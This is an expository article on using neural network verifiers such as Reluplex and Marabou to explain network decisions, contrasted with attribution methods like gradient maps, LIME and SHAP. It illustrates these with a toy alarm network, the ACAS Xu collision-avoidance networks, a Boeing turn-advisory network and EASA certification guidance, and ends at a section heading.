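# Explaining neural networks with verification tools: whether a decision can occur and which inputs produce it

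## What a verifier can be asked and what an attribution method reports

Neural network verification is a field of computer science concerned with proving or refuting statements about what a trained neural network can do. These statements usually cover infinitely many inputs, such as the statement that no small change to a photograph alters its label, or that no combination of sensor readings makes a controller accelerate. Testing cannot settle them, because each test covers a single input. Most work in the field serves safety, but verifiers, the programs that carry out the proofs, can also help explain a network. They can establish whether a situation ever occurs, find inputs that lead to it, and show which parts of an input are enough to fix a decision or what would have to change to alter it.

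Most people who want an explanation of a network use an attribution method rather than a verifier. An attribution method scores each part of the input for its importance to one output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) distinguishes selecting features from scoring them. A selected set of features answers a "why" question because fixing those features at their present values guarantees the prediction. Scores rank features by relative importance but don't provide that guarantee. The two kinds of answer can differ widely, as a network small enough to work out by hand shows.

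### Networks and queries

A network takes a list of numbers, its features, and returns one or more output scores. For a photograph, the features are the brightnesses of the pixels, each score belongs to one possible label, and the network's decision is the label with the highest score. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write such a network as a function built in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLUs make the whole network piecewise linear, meaning that the space of inputs divides into pieces and the output follows a linear formula on each piece.

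The smallest interesting case has one ReLU and two features, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with an alarm whenever y exceeds 0.5.

One can picture two smoke sensors that have to give high readings together before anything happens.

A query consists of a network, a region of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier tries to determine whether any input in the region produces an output that meets the condition. It returns a concrete input that does, a proof that none exists, or "unknown". Such an input is called a witness, or in some papers a "counterexample" or "satisfying assignment". A query is satisfiable if a witness exists and unsatisfiable otherwise.

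Marabou, a verifier developed by researchers at Stanford University, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and elsewhere, accepts queries written in a few lines of code. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of checking whether a network's first output can be at most half its second output when the first input is at least 0.1. Users can also write a query in a shared language, VNN-LIB, and give it to different verifiers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version of the language, in which a file declares the inputs and outputs of one or more networks and then lists the constraints on them. For the toy network, the constraints would be that x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1 and that y is greater than 0.5.

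### Proofs and witnesses

Engineers tend to start from a requirement ("the alarm never sounds when both sensors read low") and ask whether every input respects it. A query searches for an input that violates it. The requirement holds for every input in a region exactly when the region contains no such input, so the engineer encodes the violation as the query and hopes for the answer "unsatisfiable". In the notation of *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), the verifier searches for an input x that satisfies the input property φ while the network's output fails the output property ψ.

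Kwiatkowska and Zhang verify an example network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden layers and two outputs, y1 and y2, where y1 should never fall below y2. They encode the network as constraints, add the negated requirement y1 < y2, and run a standard optimisation solver. The solver returns "infeasible", which proves the requirement. In this example, a reader can confirm the result without a solver, because y1 is the output of a ReLU and so is never negative, and y2 is minus twice that output minus the output of another ReLU and so is never positive.

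The toy network gives one example of each outcome. Suppose the requirement is that the alarm never sounds on the unit square. The verifier searches for an input with y > 0.5, and (1, 1), where y = 1, is a witness. If the requirement is instead that y never exceeds 1, the query y > 1 is unsatisfiable because x1 + x2 is at most 2, so no reading of the two sensors can produce such an output. Either answer is informative about whether a situation can occur, because a witness is an example to inspect and a proof rules the situation out across the whole region.

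This division depends on the verifier being sound, meaning it never gives a false proof, and complete, meaning it always settles the query given enough time. Many fast methods are incomplete, so they may return "unknown" without a witness when they fail to find a proof.

Witnesses are also much easier to check than proofs. Anyone can run the network on (1, 1) and look at y. To accept a bare "unsatisfiable", a reader has to trust a large piece of software, so Marabou can, for a subset of its features, write out a certificate that a separate program checks. The rules of the annual verifier competition reflect this difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a correct proof or witness earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scored zero. The organisers generally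 do not know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid witness.

Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as a computer runs it when an output is close to a threshold. Roy and colleagues point out that verifiers often treat the network as a function on real numbers, whereas computers run it with rounded ones. Earlier editions of the competition accepted witnesses that met the constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the original requirement while another found an input that broke only the loosened version, and both answers could count as right. In 2026 the organisers checked each submitted input against the original limits without tolerance and ran the network in a fixed software environment. If the output missed the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers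 did not let that result overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference run also uses rounded arithmetic.

### One toy network, several questions

A single witness such as (1, 1) shows that an alarm is possible, but not how much of the square leads to one. In this example, the alarm sounds when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5, which cuts off a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5). Its two short sides have length 0.5, so it covers 12.5% of the square. This triangle is the preimage of the alarm, meaning the set of all inputs that lead to that output. For networks of realistic size, finding a preimage takes much more than one query.

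Other questions start from a particular input. At (0.2, 0.2) the sum inside the ReLU is −0.6, so y = 0 and there is no alarm. Verifiers are commonly used to test how secure such a decision is by letting every feature move by at most epsilon, which defines a perturbation region around the input. In the toy case x1 + x2 can then rise to 0.4 + 2 × epsilon, and an alarm needs more than 1.5, so the decision is safe for any epsilon up to 0.55. The query is therefore unsatisfiable with epsilon at 0.5, but at 0.6 it has the witness (0.8, 0.8), where y = 0.6.

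A query can also fix some features at their current values and let the others vary over the whole square. With two features, there are four such queries.

| Held at 0.2 | Free between 0 and 1 | Largest possible y | Can the alarm sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | neither | 0 | no |
| x1 | x2 | 0.2 | no |
| x2 | x1 | 0.2 | no |
| neither | x1 and x2 | 1 | yes, for example at (1, 1) |

A sufficient explanation, which many papers call an "abductive explanation", is a set of features whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take within the region. In the table, x1 alone is a sufficient explanation for "no alarm", and so is x2 alone. The two are equally correct, and a user who receives only the first should not conclude that x2 is irrelevant.

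Such a set is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it, and minimum if no smaller such set exists. The distinction makes no difference for the toy network, but it can for others. For example, a device might sound when switch A is on, or when B and C are both on. If all three are on, the set of B and C is minimal, since neither is enough without the other, but the minimum set contains only A.

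A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision while the other features stay fixed. At (0.2, 0.2) the only one is the pair x1 and x2, because changing a single reading never brings y above 0.2. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines both sufficient and contrastive explanations. A sufficient explanation is a "for all" claim, so a verifier confirms it by finding a query unsatisfiable, while a contrastive explanation is a "there exists" claim, so a witness confirms it.

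Their own example is nearly the reverse of the toy network. A classifier with three binary features outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if feature 3 is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), it outputs 0. The only minimal sufficient explanation is the pair of features 2 and 3, while the minimal contrastive explanations are feature 2 alone and feature 3 alone.

Every sufficient explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive one. If a pair shared none, changing the contrastive features could change the decision while the sufficient features stayed fixed, so the sufficient set would not be sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues use the full form of this result, which is that the minimal sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. An algorithm that has found all the explanations of one kind can therefore compute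 the other kind from them.

A contrastive explanation identifies features whose change makes a different decision possible but not guaranteed. Changing both x1 and x2 can cause an alarm, but at (0.3, 0.9) both readings have changed and y is still only 0.2. Ignatiev and colleagues stress this point and propose a stronger kind of explanation, which also specifies the new values and the features that must stay the same to guarantee that the decision changes.

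These answers also depend on the region. If each reading can move by at most 0.5 from (0.2, 0.2), no alarm is possible, so the empty set is a sufficient explanation and there is no contrastive explanation. Someone who reads "x1 is enough" therefore needs to know which inputs that claim covers.

Holding features at exact values is also a rather narrow way to describe what fixes a decision. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues show this in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, using a network with two ReLUs and three features between 0 and 4. For the input (1, 1, 3), holding x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 guarantees the class, and neither value does so alone. But any input with x1 + x3 of at least 4 belongs to the same class, because the evidence for the rival class passes through a ReLU of x2 − x1 − x3, which stays at zero since x2 never exceeds 4. This inequality covers a three-dimensional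 region of the input space, and the two exact values cover only a line within it. For the toy network, the corresponding condition is that x1 + x2 is at most 1.5, which holds for exactly the inputs that raise no alarm.

### Scores for the same input

Attribution methods also start from one input. What they return is a number for each feature.

The oldest of the three methods here is the gradient map, or saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They approximate the network's score for a label by a linear function near the given image. The slope of that function for each pixel is the derivative of the score, and its absolute value is the pixel's importance. In a colour image, each pixel has one derivative per colour channel, and they use the largest absolute value. One backward pass through the network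 computes all the derivatives. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still explains a large gradient as marking a pixel where a small change would most change the prediction.

At (0.2, 0.2) the toy network's gradient is zero for both features. A ReLU passes a derivative back only when its input is positive, and here the input is −0.6. The zero gradient correctly indicates that no tiny change to either reading affects y. However, a network that outputs 0 everywhere and can never sound an alarm would have the same gradient. At (0.6, 0.6) the gradient is 1 for each feature, though the toy network doesn't sound an alarm there either.

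LIME samples a wider neighbourhood. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) generate altered copies of the input by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. They run the network on every copy and weight each copy by its closeness to the original. Then they fit a linear model with a limited number of nonzero coefficients to the weighted results and use those coefficients as the explanation. The explanation depends on the weighting. Fitting such a model to the toy network around (0.2, 0.2), with weight only on very close samples, makes every coefficient 0 because every output is 0. A broader weighting includes samples from the sloping part of the function, and the coefficients become positive. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a locally faithful model need not be globally faithful, and that a strongly nonlinear network may have no faithful linear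 explanation even close to the input.

SHAP scores features using the Shapley value, which in game theory divides a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as players. The payoff of a set of features is the model's expected output given only the present values of those features. A feature's score is the change in expected output when it joins a set, averaged over every order in which the features could join. With n features, the change from adding the feature to a set S has weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! in this average.

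Suppose the toy network outputs 1 for "no alarm" and 0 for "alarm", and unknown features are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With neither feature known, the expected output is 0.875, since 12.5% of possible inputs lead to an alarm. Once x1 is known to be 0.2, the expected output rises to 1, because no value of x2 can then cause an alarm. Learning x2 after that adds nothing. So x1 contributes 0.125 if it is revealed first and 0 if it is revealed second, which averages to 0.0625. By symmetry, x2 also scores 0.0625.

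The gradient does not show whether an alarm can occur, but the exact Shapley values give indirect evidence. Lundberg and Lee require the scores to add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output. Here that difference is 1 − 0.875 = 0.125, which is the alarm's share of the square. A reader who knows this rule and has exact scores for this yes-or-no output could infer that some inputs set off the alarm, but the scores do not identify such an input. Scores of 0 would not show that an alarm is impossible. If the unknown readings came only from the range 0 to 0.7, their sum would never exceed 1.4 and both scores would be 0, although (1, 1) would still set off the alarm.

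In practice the scores are rarely exact, because the number of sets doubles with each additional feature. Estimates from samples can miss rare events. If the alarm's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the triangle shrinks to 0.005% of the square, and 5,000 uniform samples would contain no alarm about 78% of the time. An estimate from a sample with no alarms would give both features a score of zero. The verifier's task hardly changes, and (1, 1) is still a witness. Létoffé and colleagues separately object that SHAP scores can mislead even when they are exact.

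### What each approach requires

A verifier works on the network itself, so it needs the weights and the arrangement of the layers, usually as a file in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained networks. It also needs a region, meaning the set of inputs that somebody has chosen to check, and a condition written as inequalities on the outputs. The region and condition are unusually easy to specify for the toy network, because its two features have natural limits and the alarm has a threshold.

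Verification can also be slow. Isac notes that in the worst case the search grows exponentially with the size of the network, since each ReLU may require the verifier to consider zero and nonzero outputs separately. Good verifiers avoid most of these splits, but they can't guarantee an answer within a given time. As an indication of the usual scale, the rules of the 2026 competition allowed up to six hours in total for a set of related queries, for instance 100 queries with a limit of 3.6 minutes each.

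Attribution methods require less than verifiers do. A gradient map needs derivatives, which in practice require access to the inside of the network, but one backward pass is enough to compute them. SHAP needs a distribution from which to draw the missing features, and the choice of distribution affects the scores much as the choice of region affects a proof. LIME needs only the ability to run the model and read its output. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues used it with 5,000 samples to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception image classifier took about ten minutes. Someone who can reach a model only over the internet can use LIME on it but not a verifier, which needs the network itself.

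## Whether an aircraft collision-avoidance network can ever give a forbidden advisory

Some networks in aviation are nearly as easy to describe to a verifier as the toy alarm, because they have only a few inputs with known limits. The best-known belong to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes measurements of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and advises whether and how to turn. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a verifier of the same name and used it to check ten requirements on these networks. Researchers still use the networks as a benchmark. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) point out that researchers usually check one advisory at a time rather than a whole encounter.

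### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives advice for every input between the entries. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider insufficient for a continuous network.

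Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses among 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds).

Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five outputs are scores for the five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The network's advisory is the one with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually output the class with the highest score.

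### Two requirements written as queries

Katz and colleagues' third requirement forbids the network from reporting "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is approaching head-on. Their eighth applies when the intruder is behind the aircraft and there is plenty of time before the two reach the same altitude. If the network last advised "weak left", it should either repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict". The verifier searches for a violation of each requirement.

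| | Intruder head-on | Intruder behind |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 42 of the 45 | 1 |
| Distance (feet) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 0 to 60,760 |
| Angle to intruder (radians) | −0.06 to 0.06 | −3.14 to −2.36 |
| Intruder's relative heading (radians) | at least 3.10 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | at least 980 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | at least 960 | 600 to 1,200 |
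| Output condition | "clear of conflict" scores lowest | neither "clear of conflict" nor "weak left" scores lowest |
| Answer | unsatisfiable on all 42 | satisfiable |
| Running time | 7.8 hours in total | 11.1 hours |

Half a turn is about 3.14 radians, so a relative heading of at least 3.10 means the two aircraft are flying almost directly towards each other. The verifier proved that none of the 42 networks outputs "clear of conflict" anywhere in that region. But the region is narrow. The proof doesn't cover an intruder at 2,000 feet, and at these speeds the aircraft would close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second.

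When the intruder is behind, the network can give one of the other three advisories. The verifier found a specific encounter, called a witness, in which it does so and the lookup table gives a different advisory. This confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations. Katz and colleagues reported that retraining would address the problem.

All ten requirements together gave 171 requirement-network pairs. Reluplex proved that the requirement held in 130 pairs, found violations in 36 and timed out on 5.

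| Requirement | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 |
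| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": repeat it or report "clear of conflict" | 1 violated | 11.1 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proved | 27.7 |
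| 10. Intruder far away (on a different network from 6): "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 5.5 |

The recorded times add up to about ten days. All 45 networks have the same number of ReLUs, so network size alone doesn't explain how long the checks took. Requirement 4 covers a small region of inputs and took about five minutes per network. Requirement 7 covers nearly every encounter that its network can receive, and the verifier never determined whether it holds.

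The researchers judged the 35 violations of requirement 2 to be acceptable behaviour, not defects. The networks strongly favour the advisory they gave last, so after a turn advisory they may rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option even when the intruder is far away. The witnesses led the engineers to revise their expectation, and the networks were left unchanged.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

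Nearly everything in such a query is linear. The limits on the inputs and the comparisons between scores are linear inequalities, and each layer's weighted sums are linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, can decide whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. The ReLUs are the only obstacle, because each follows one linear rule for negative inputs and another for positive ones.

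For a network with 300 ReLUs, running simplex on every combination of these two cases would take 2^300 runs, a 91-digit number. Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", postpones choosing between the cases for as long as it can.

It gives every ReLU two variables, one for the input and one for the output, and at first doesn't require the output to equal the ReLU of the input.

1. Every variable starts at 0. If some variable lies outside its permitted range, a simplex step moves it back inside and adjusts the variables linked to it by an equation.
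2. Once all the ranges hold, the solver looks for a ReLU whose output isn't max(0, input). It changes one of the two values to match the other, which may push another variable out of range and send the search back to step 1.
3. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, the solver splits the query. One branch requires the ReLU's input to be at least 0, the other at most 0, and within each branch the ReLU is linear.
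4. If a variable is out of range and no other variable in its equation can move to bring it back, the branch has no solution and the solver abandons it.

The query is satisfiable as soon as the current values satisfy every range and every ReLU constraint, and the input values among them are the witness. It is unsatisfiable if every branch fails.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two ReLUs that receive x and −x, and an output that equals x whenever x is between 0 and 1. The solver has to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. The equation for the output then forces the first ReLU's output up to 0.5, but that ReLU's input is still 0. The solver raises that input to 0.5, which forces x to 0.5 as well. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5, and its output is already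 the correct 0. All the constraints now hold, so the solver has found a witness, x = 0.5, without splitting.

Tracking ranges also avoids further splits. If the limits on earlier variables imply that a ReLU's input must be positive, the ReLU is linear and does not need to be split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs tightened the ranges enough to settle all the others. For the ten requirements, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69 for each group of results, far below 300. The total number of splits could still be enormous, exceeding 1.5 million for requirement 1.

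Case splitting also made more general tools time out. The researchers gave eight simple satisfiable queries to Reluplex, four general-purpose logic solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Its logs showed that it was fast exactly when it needed no case splits. Two of the logic solvers solved two queries each, and the other two solved none.

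### Why some queries must be expected to take very long

Better bookkeeping is unlikely to remove the problem altogether, because deciding such a query is NP-complete. This means that a yes-answer is quick to check, since it comes with an input that satisfies the query. It also means that deciding the query is at least as hard as every other problem whose yes-answers are quick to check, including many for which decades of research have found no fast method.

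Katz and colleagues show the hardness by turning a classic logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three terms, and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause with terms q1, q2 and q3:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

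If all three terms are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the clause is 0. If at least one term is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the clause is 1. The network's output is the sum of all the clauses. If the puzzle has 50 clauses, any input that makes the output 50 is a solution, and if no such input exists, the puzzle has no solution.

Each input x must also be exactly 0 or 1. One more ReLU per input can ensure this. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1, so the query can require the expression to equal 0. The expression Katz and colleagues give for this step also allows x = 0.5, but the theorem holds with the one given here. A verifier that answered every query quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

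The result concerns the worst case, so a particular question about a particular aircraft network may not be hard. Checking the head-on requirement, for example, took about eleven minutes per network. But the result does mean that timeouts are normal and users have to plan for them.

### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Many current verifiers do less searching for a consistent set of values and more calculating of how high or low the output could go. If a query requires y to exceed 0.6, and a quick calculation shows that y can't exceed 0.5 anywhere in the region, the query is unsatisfiable. This conclusion holds even if the calculation overestimates the maximum of y, as long as it never underestimates it.

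Linear bounds make such a calculation possible. If a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1, its graph is flat up to z = 0 and then rises to 1. The straight line (z + 1)/2 joins the two ends of the graph and lies on or above it between them. Any line a × z with a slope a between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph. At z = 0, the upper line gives 0.5 where the true value is 0, a gap that comes from replacing a bent function with a straight one. For a general range from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l).

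A network with two ReLUs shows how the lines combine. Let

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), with x between −1 and 1,

and let the query's condition be y > 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5, but the verifier doesn't know that yet. If it considers only ranges, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1. That settles nothing.

Linear bounds do better because they keep track of the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x. The first ReLU is at most (x + 1)/2. The second has an input between −3 and 1, and a line with slope 1/4 gives a lower bound of (2x − 1)/4. Subtracting the second from the first gives

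y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4 = 0.75.

The terms in x cancel. The bound improves from 1 to 0.75 but is still above 0.6, so a verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown".

Branch and bound continues by cutting the query into smaller ones. Suppose it splits at x = 0.

- For x ≤ 0, both ReLUs receive inputs of at most 0, so y = 0 and this piece contains no witness.
- For x ≥ 0, the first ReLU is simply x. The second now has an input between −1 and 1, and a lower line with slope 1/2 gives y ≤ x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5. This piece contains no witness either.

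One split was enough to answer the query, although the second ReLU can still be on or off in the second piece. If the condition had been y > 0.4, the bound of 0.5 would not have ruled out the second piece, and the verifier would have tried some inputs there or split again. The input x = 0.5 is a witness for that condition because it gives y = 0.5.

In a deep network, the verifier works backward from the output one layer at a time. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line where a larger ReLU value would raise the output, and with its lower line where a larger value would reduce the output. The result is a single linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to calculate. This pass takes little more computation than running the network a few times, so a verifier can bound thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Alpha-beta-CROWN, a widely used verifier, works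 this way and also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bounds.

A verifier can split the problem into cases at a ReLU, as Reluplex does, or by dividing the range of an input. Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, but poorly for photographs, where halving the range of one pixel among thousands hardly changes the bounds.

### Certificates for a "no"

A verifier that finds no witness can still produce evidence for that result, as the same small network shows. Reluplex did not produce such evidence. It used rounded arithmetic for speed, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues state that this increases confidence in the answers but doesn't guarantee them, so the 130 proofs depend on both the program and its rounding. They named externally checkable proofs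 as a goal for later work. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, now partly meets that goal with its certificates.

A certificate records the splits and, for each final piece, a short calculation that ends in a contradiction. Any ReLU's output is at least 0 and at least as large as its input. So on the piece with x ≥ 0, the second ReLU's output, r, satisfies r ≥ 0 and r ≥ 2x − 1. Adding half of each inequality gives r ≥ x − 0.5. Since y = x − r, y is at most 0.5, which contradicts y > 0.6. The certificate for this piece consists of two multipliers, both one half. On the piece with x ≤ 0, the contradiction is immediate.

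Farkas' lemma, a theorem from linear algebra, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. To check a certificate, a program only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the pieces together cover the whole region, so it can be much shorter than the verifier and easier to trust. But a search with a million splits can produce a certificate with about a million pieces, while a witness for an ACAS Xu network is always five numbers.

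### Questions to a network that had already flown

ACAS Xu has a lookup table that specifies the right answer for a large sample of inputs, but many networks have no such reference. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes one, a Boeing collision-avoidance network that Cofer examined with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning in simulated flights, penalizing it if the aircraft came within 2,000 metres of an intruder and rewarding it for returning to its route. It had then flown in a controlled experiment with two real light aircraft, in a system that could switch to a conventional backup planner.

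The network is smaller than those of ACAS Xu. It has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each, and one output, a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second to the left or right. Marabou accepted only linear constraints, so the researchers had to change how they represented two features. The output passed through a smooth curve, tanh, which they removed by translating each condition on the turn rate into a condition on the value before the curve. The two conditions are equivalent because tanh always increases. One input also depended on two others through a sine. The researchers made this relation linear by fixing the angle to the destination in each query, so each answer holds only for the chosen angle.

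Marabou confirmed that, as the engineers expected, the network always advises turning away from the intruder when the two aircraft fly in the same direction and are less than 2,750 metres apart.

It also exposed an unintended behaviour at the edge of the safety zone. When the intruder is exactly 2,000 metres away, the next turn should not reduce the distance. The distance's rate of change involves cosines, which Marabou can't process. But the researchers showed that, when both aircraft fly at the same speed, the distance shrinks if the turn over the next second, in degrees, exceeds the difference between their headings. This condition is linear. They considered only heading differences of less than 3 degrees, because beyond that the aircraft can't turn fast enough for the network's choice to matter. For every intruder direction they sampled between 0 and 180 degrees, Marabou found an input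 for which the network let the aircraft enter the zone although another turn would have kept it out.

Such a violation breaches the one distance that the training was meant to protect, though it is less serious than a collision. The two aircraft fly almost parallel, and at the speeds in the simulation (50 to 70 metres per second) the gap shrinks by at most about 7 metres in a second. The network might also correct the error a moment later, but queries about one decision can't determine whether it does.

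The researchers then checked six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach, an intruder overtaking from behind and a distant intruder. The network did not behave as expected in five of them. They also tested how easily the direction of the turn changes around five sample inputs. At one of these, changing the inputs by no more than 0.02, on a scale where the four angles run from −1 to 1, changed the advisory from a strong left turn to a right turn. In flight, such a network could alternate between the two advisories.

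Flight tests had not revealed these conditions, and code coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, would not have helped. Engineers certify avionics software by testing each requirement and recording how much of the code those tests run. In ordinary software, code that these tests never run may implement a function nobody asked for. A neural network runs the same multiplications and ReLUs for every input, so a few tests can cover 100% of its code, as Cofer notes, without showing whether it has unintended behaviour.

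The violations lie at the edge of the safety zone, with the aircraft on nearly parallel headings. Simulated flights seldom reach such states, so the researchers inferred that the network had probably seen too few examples there to learn what to do. They did not test this by retraining. As a remedy, engineers can add the witnesses to the training data, with the correct turn for each, or start new simulations from them.

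### What EASA accepts such answers as evidence for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked with Cofer's employer, the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, on whether answers like these could count towards certification. Their joint report of April 2023 deals with formal methods, which are tools based on mathematical proof, including verifiers. According to EASA's summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, these methods can help assess a network's stability under small changes to the input, its robustness in unusual conditions, and its compliance with intended behaviour. The head-on requirement for ACAS Xu concerns intended behaviour.

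The example in that report is a network that estimates how much useful life remains in an aircraft's mechanical bearings, a more modest task than collision avoidance. It is meant for maintenance staff on the ground. The partners recommend no particular tool and conclude that the tools need further development to handle larger networks.

EASA's guidance is more cautious. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, calls formal methods a promising way to demonstrate robustness but adds that they appear "limited to local evaluations", meaning checks around individual inputs. EASA also suggests using them to find damaging inputs and adding these to the training data. It recommends tests for the separate objective of showing that a trained network meets its requirements. Proving that an advisory never occurs anywhere in a region goes further than either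 of these uses of formal methods, and the ACAS Xu results show that it is possible for small networks.

The agency has since moved towards formal rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 the agency announced a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, the method used for the Boeing network, and to systems that operate with no human present (EASA, 2026).

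None of this is yet a rule that a verifier's proof is sufficient. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they have verified a model's performance, generalisation and robustness, but doesn't mention formal methods. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026) describes the industry bodies' own standard for certifying machine learning, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, as still in development. For now an applicant can offer a proof as part of the evidence, most plausibly for a small network with a few well-defined sensor inputs. Cofer's proposal limits the most safety-critical uses to networks of that kind.

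### How much a yes or no explains

One could object that an answer such as "unsatisfiable" explains little. It establishes that the ACAS Xu networks never report "clear of conflict" in a certain head-on encounter, but it doesn't show which measurements rule the advisory out, how close the networks come to giving it, or whether they would behave the same way at twice the distance.

The objection is fair for a single proof, but a satisfiable query returns a witness, which is a complete encounter that an engineer can replay, compare with the lookup table and show to a pilot. From the 35 witnesses for requirement 2, the engineers recognised that the networks tend to keep their previous advisory. The verifier supplied only the cases, and the engineers had to find this general pattern themselves. An attribution method could then score the five measurements at one of these inputs, but it could not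 have found the input.

A series of queries can also provide much of the information that a single proof leaves out. Katz and colleagues used this approach to test the stability of an advisory. They let every measurement vary by up to epsilon around one sample input and searched for a change of advisory. At an epsilon of 0.05, the verifier took 24 seconds to find a change, and at 0.025 it took about ten minutes to prove that none exists. The largest safe epsilon must therefore lie between these values, and repeatedly halving the interval would locate it to any desired precision. An engineer could treat the head-on requirement in the same way, moving the intruder farther out in steps to find the distance at which "clear of conflict" first becomes possible.

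This takes computing time, which can rise steeply as the region grows. Around another sample input, the proof took 6 seconds for an epsilon of 0.01 and 4 hours for 0.1. The person asking the questions also has to suspect where the interesting boundaries are.

A verifier stops at the first witness it finds, so a user can't tell whether that input is a rare case at the edge of the region or one of a vast number. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev partly avoided this problem by repeating their query for many directions of the intruder. A violation in every direction pointed to a gap in the training, whereas a single violation could have looked like an isolated case.

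## Finding every input that leads to a chosen output

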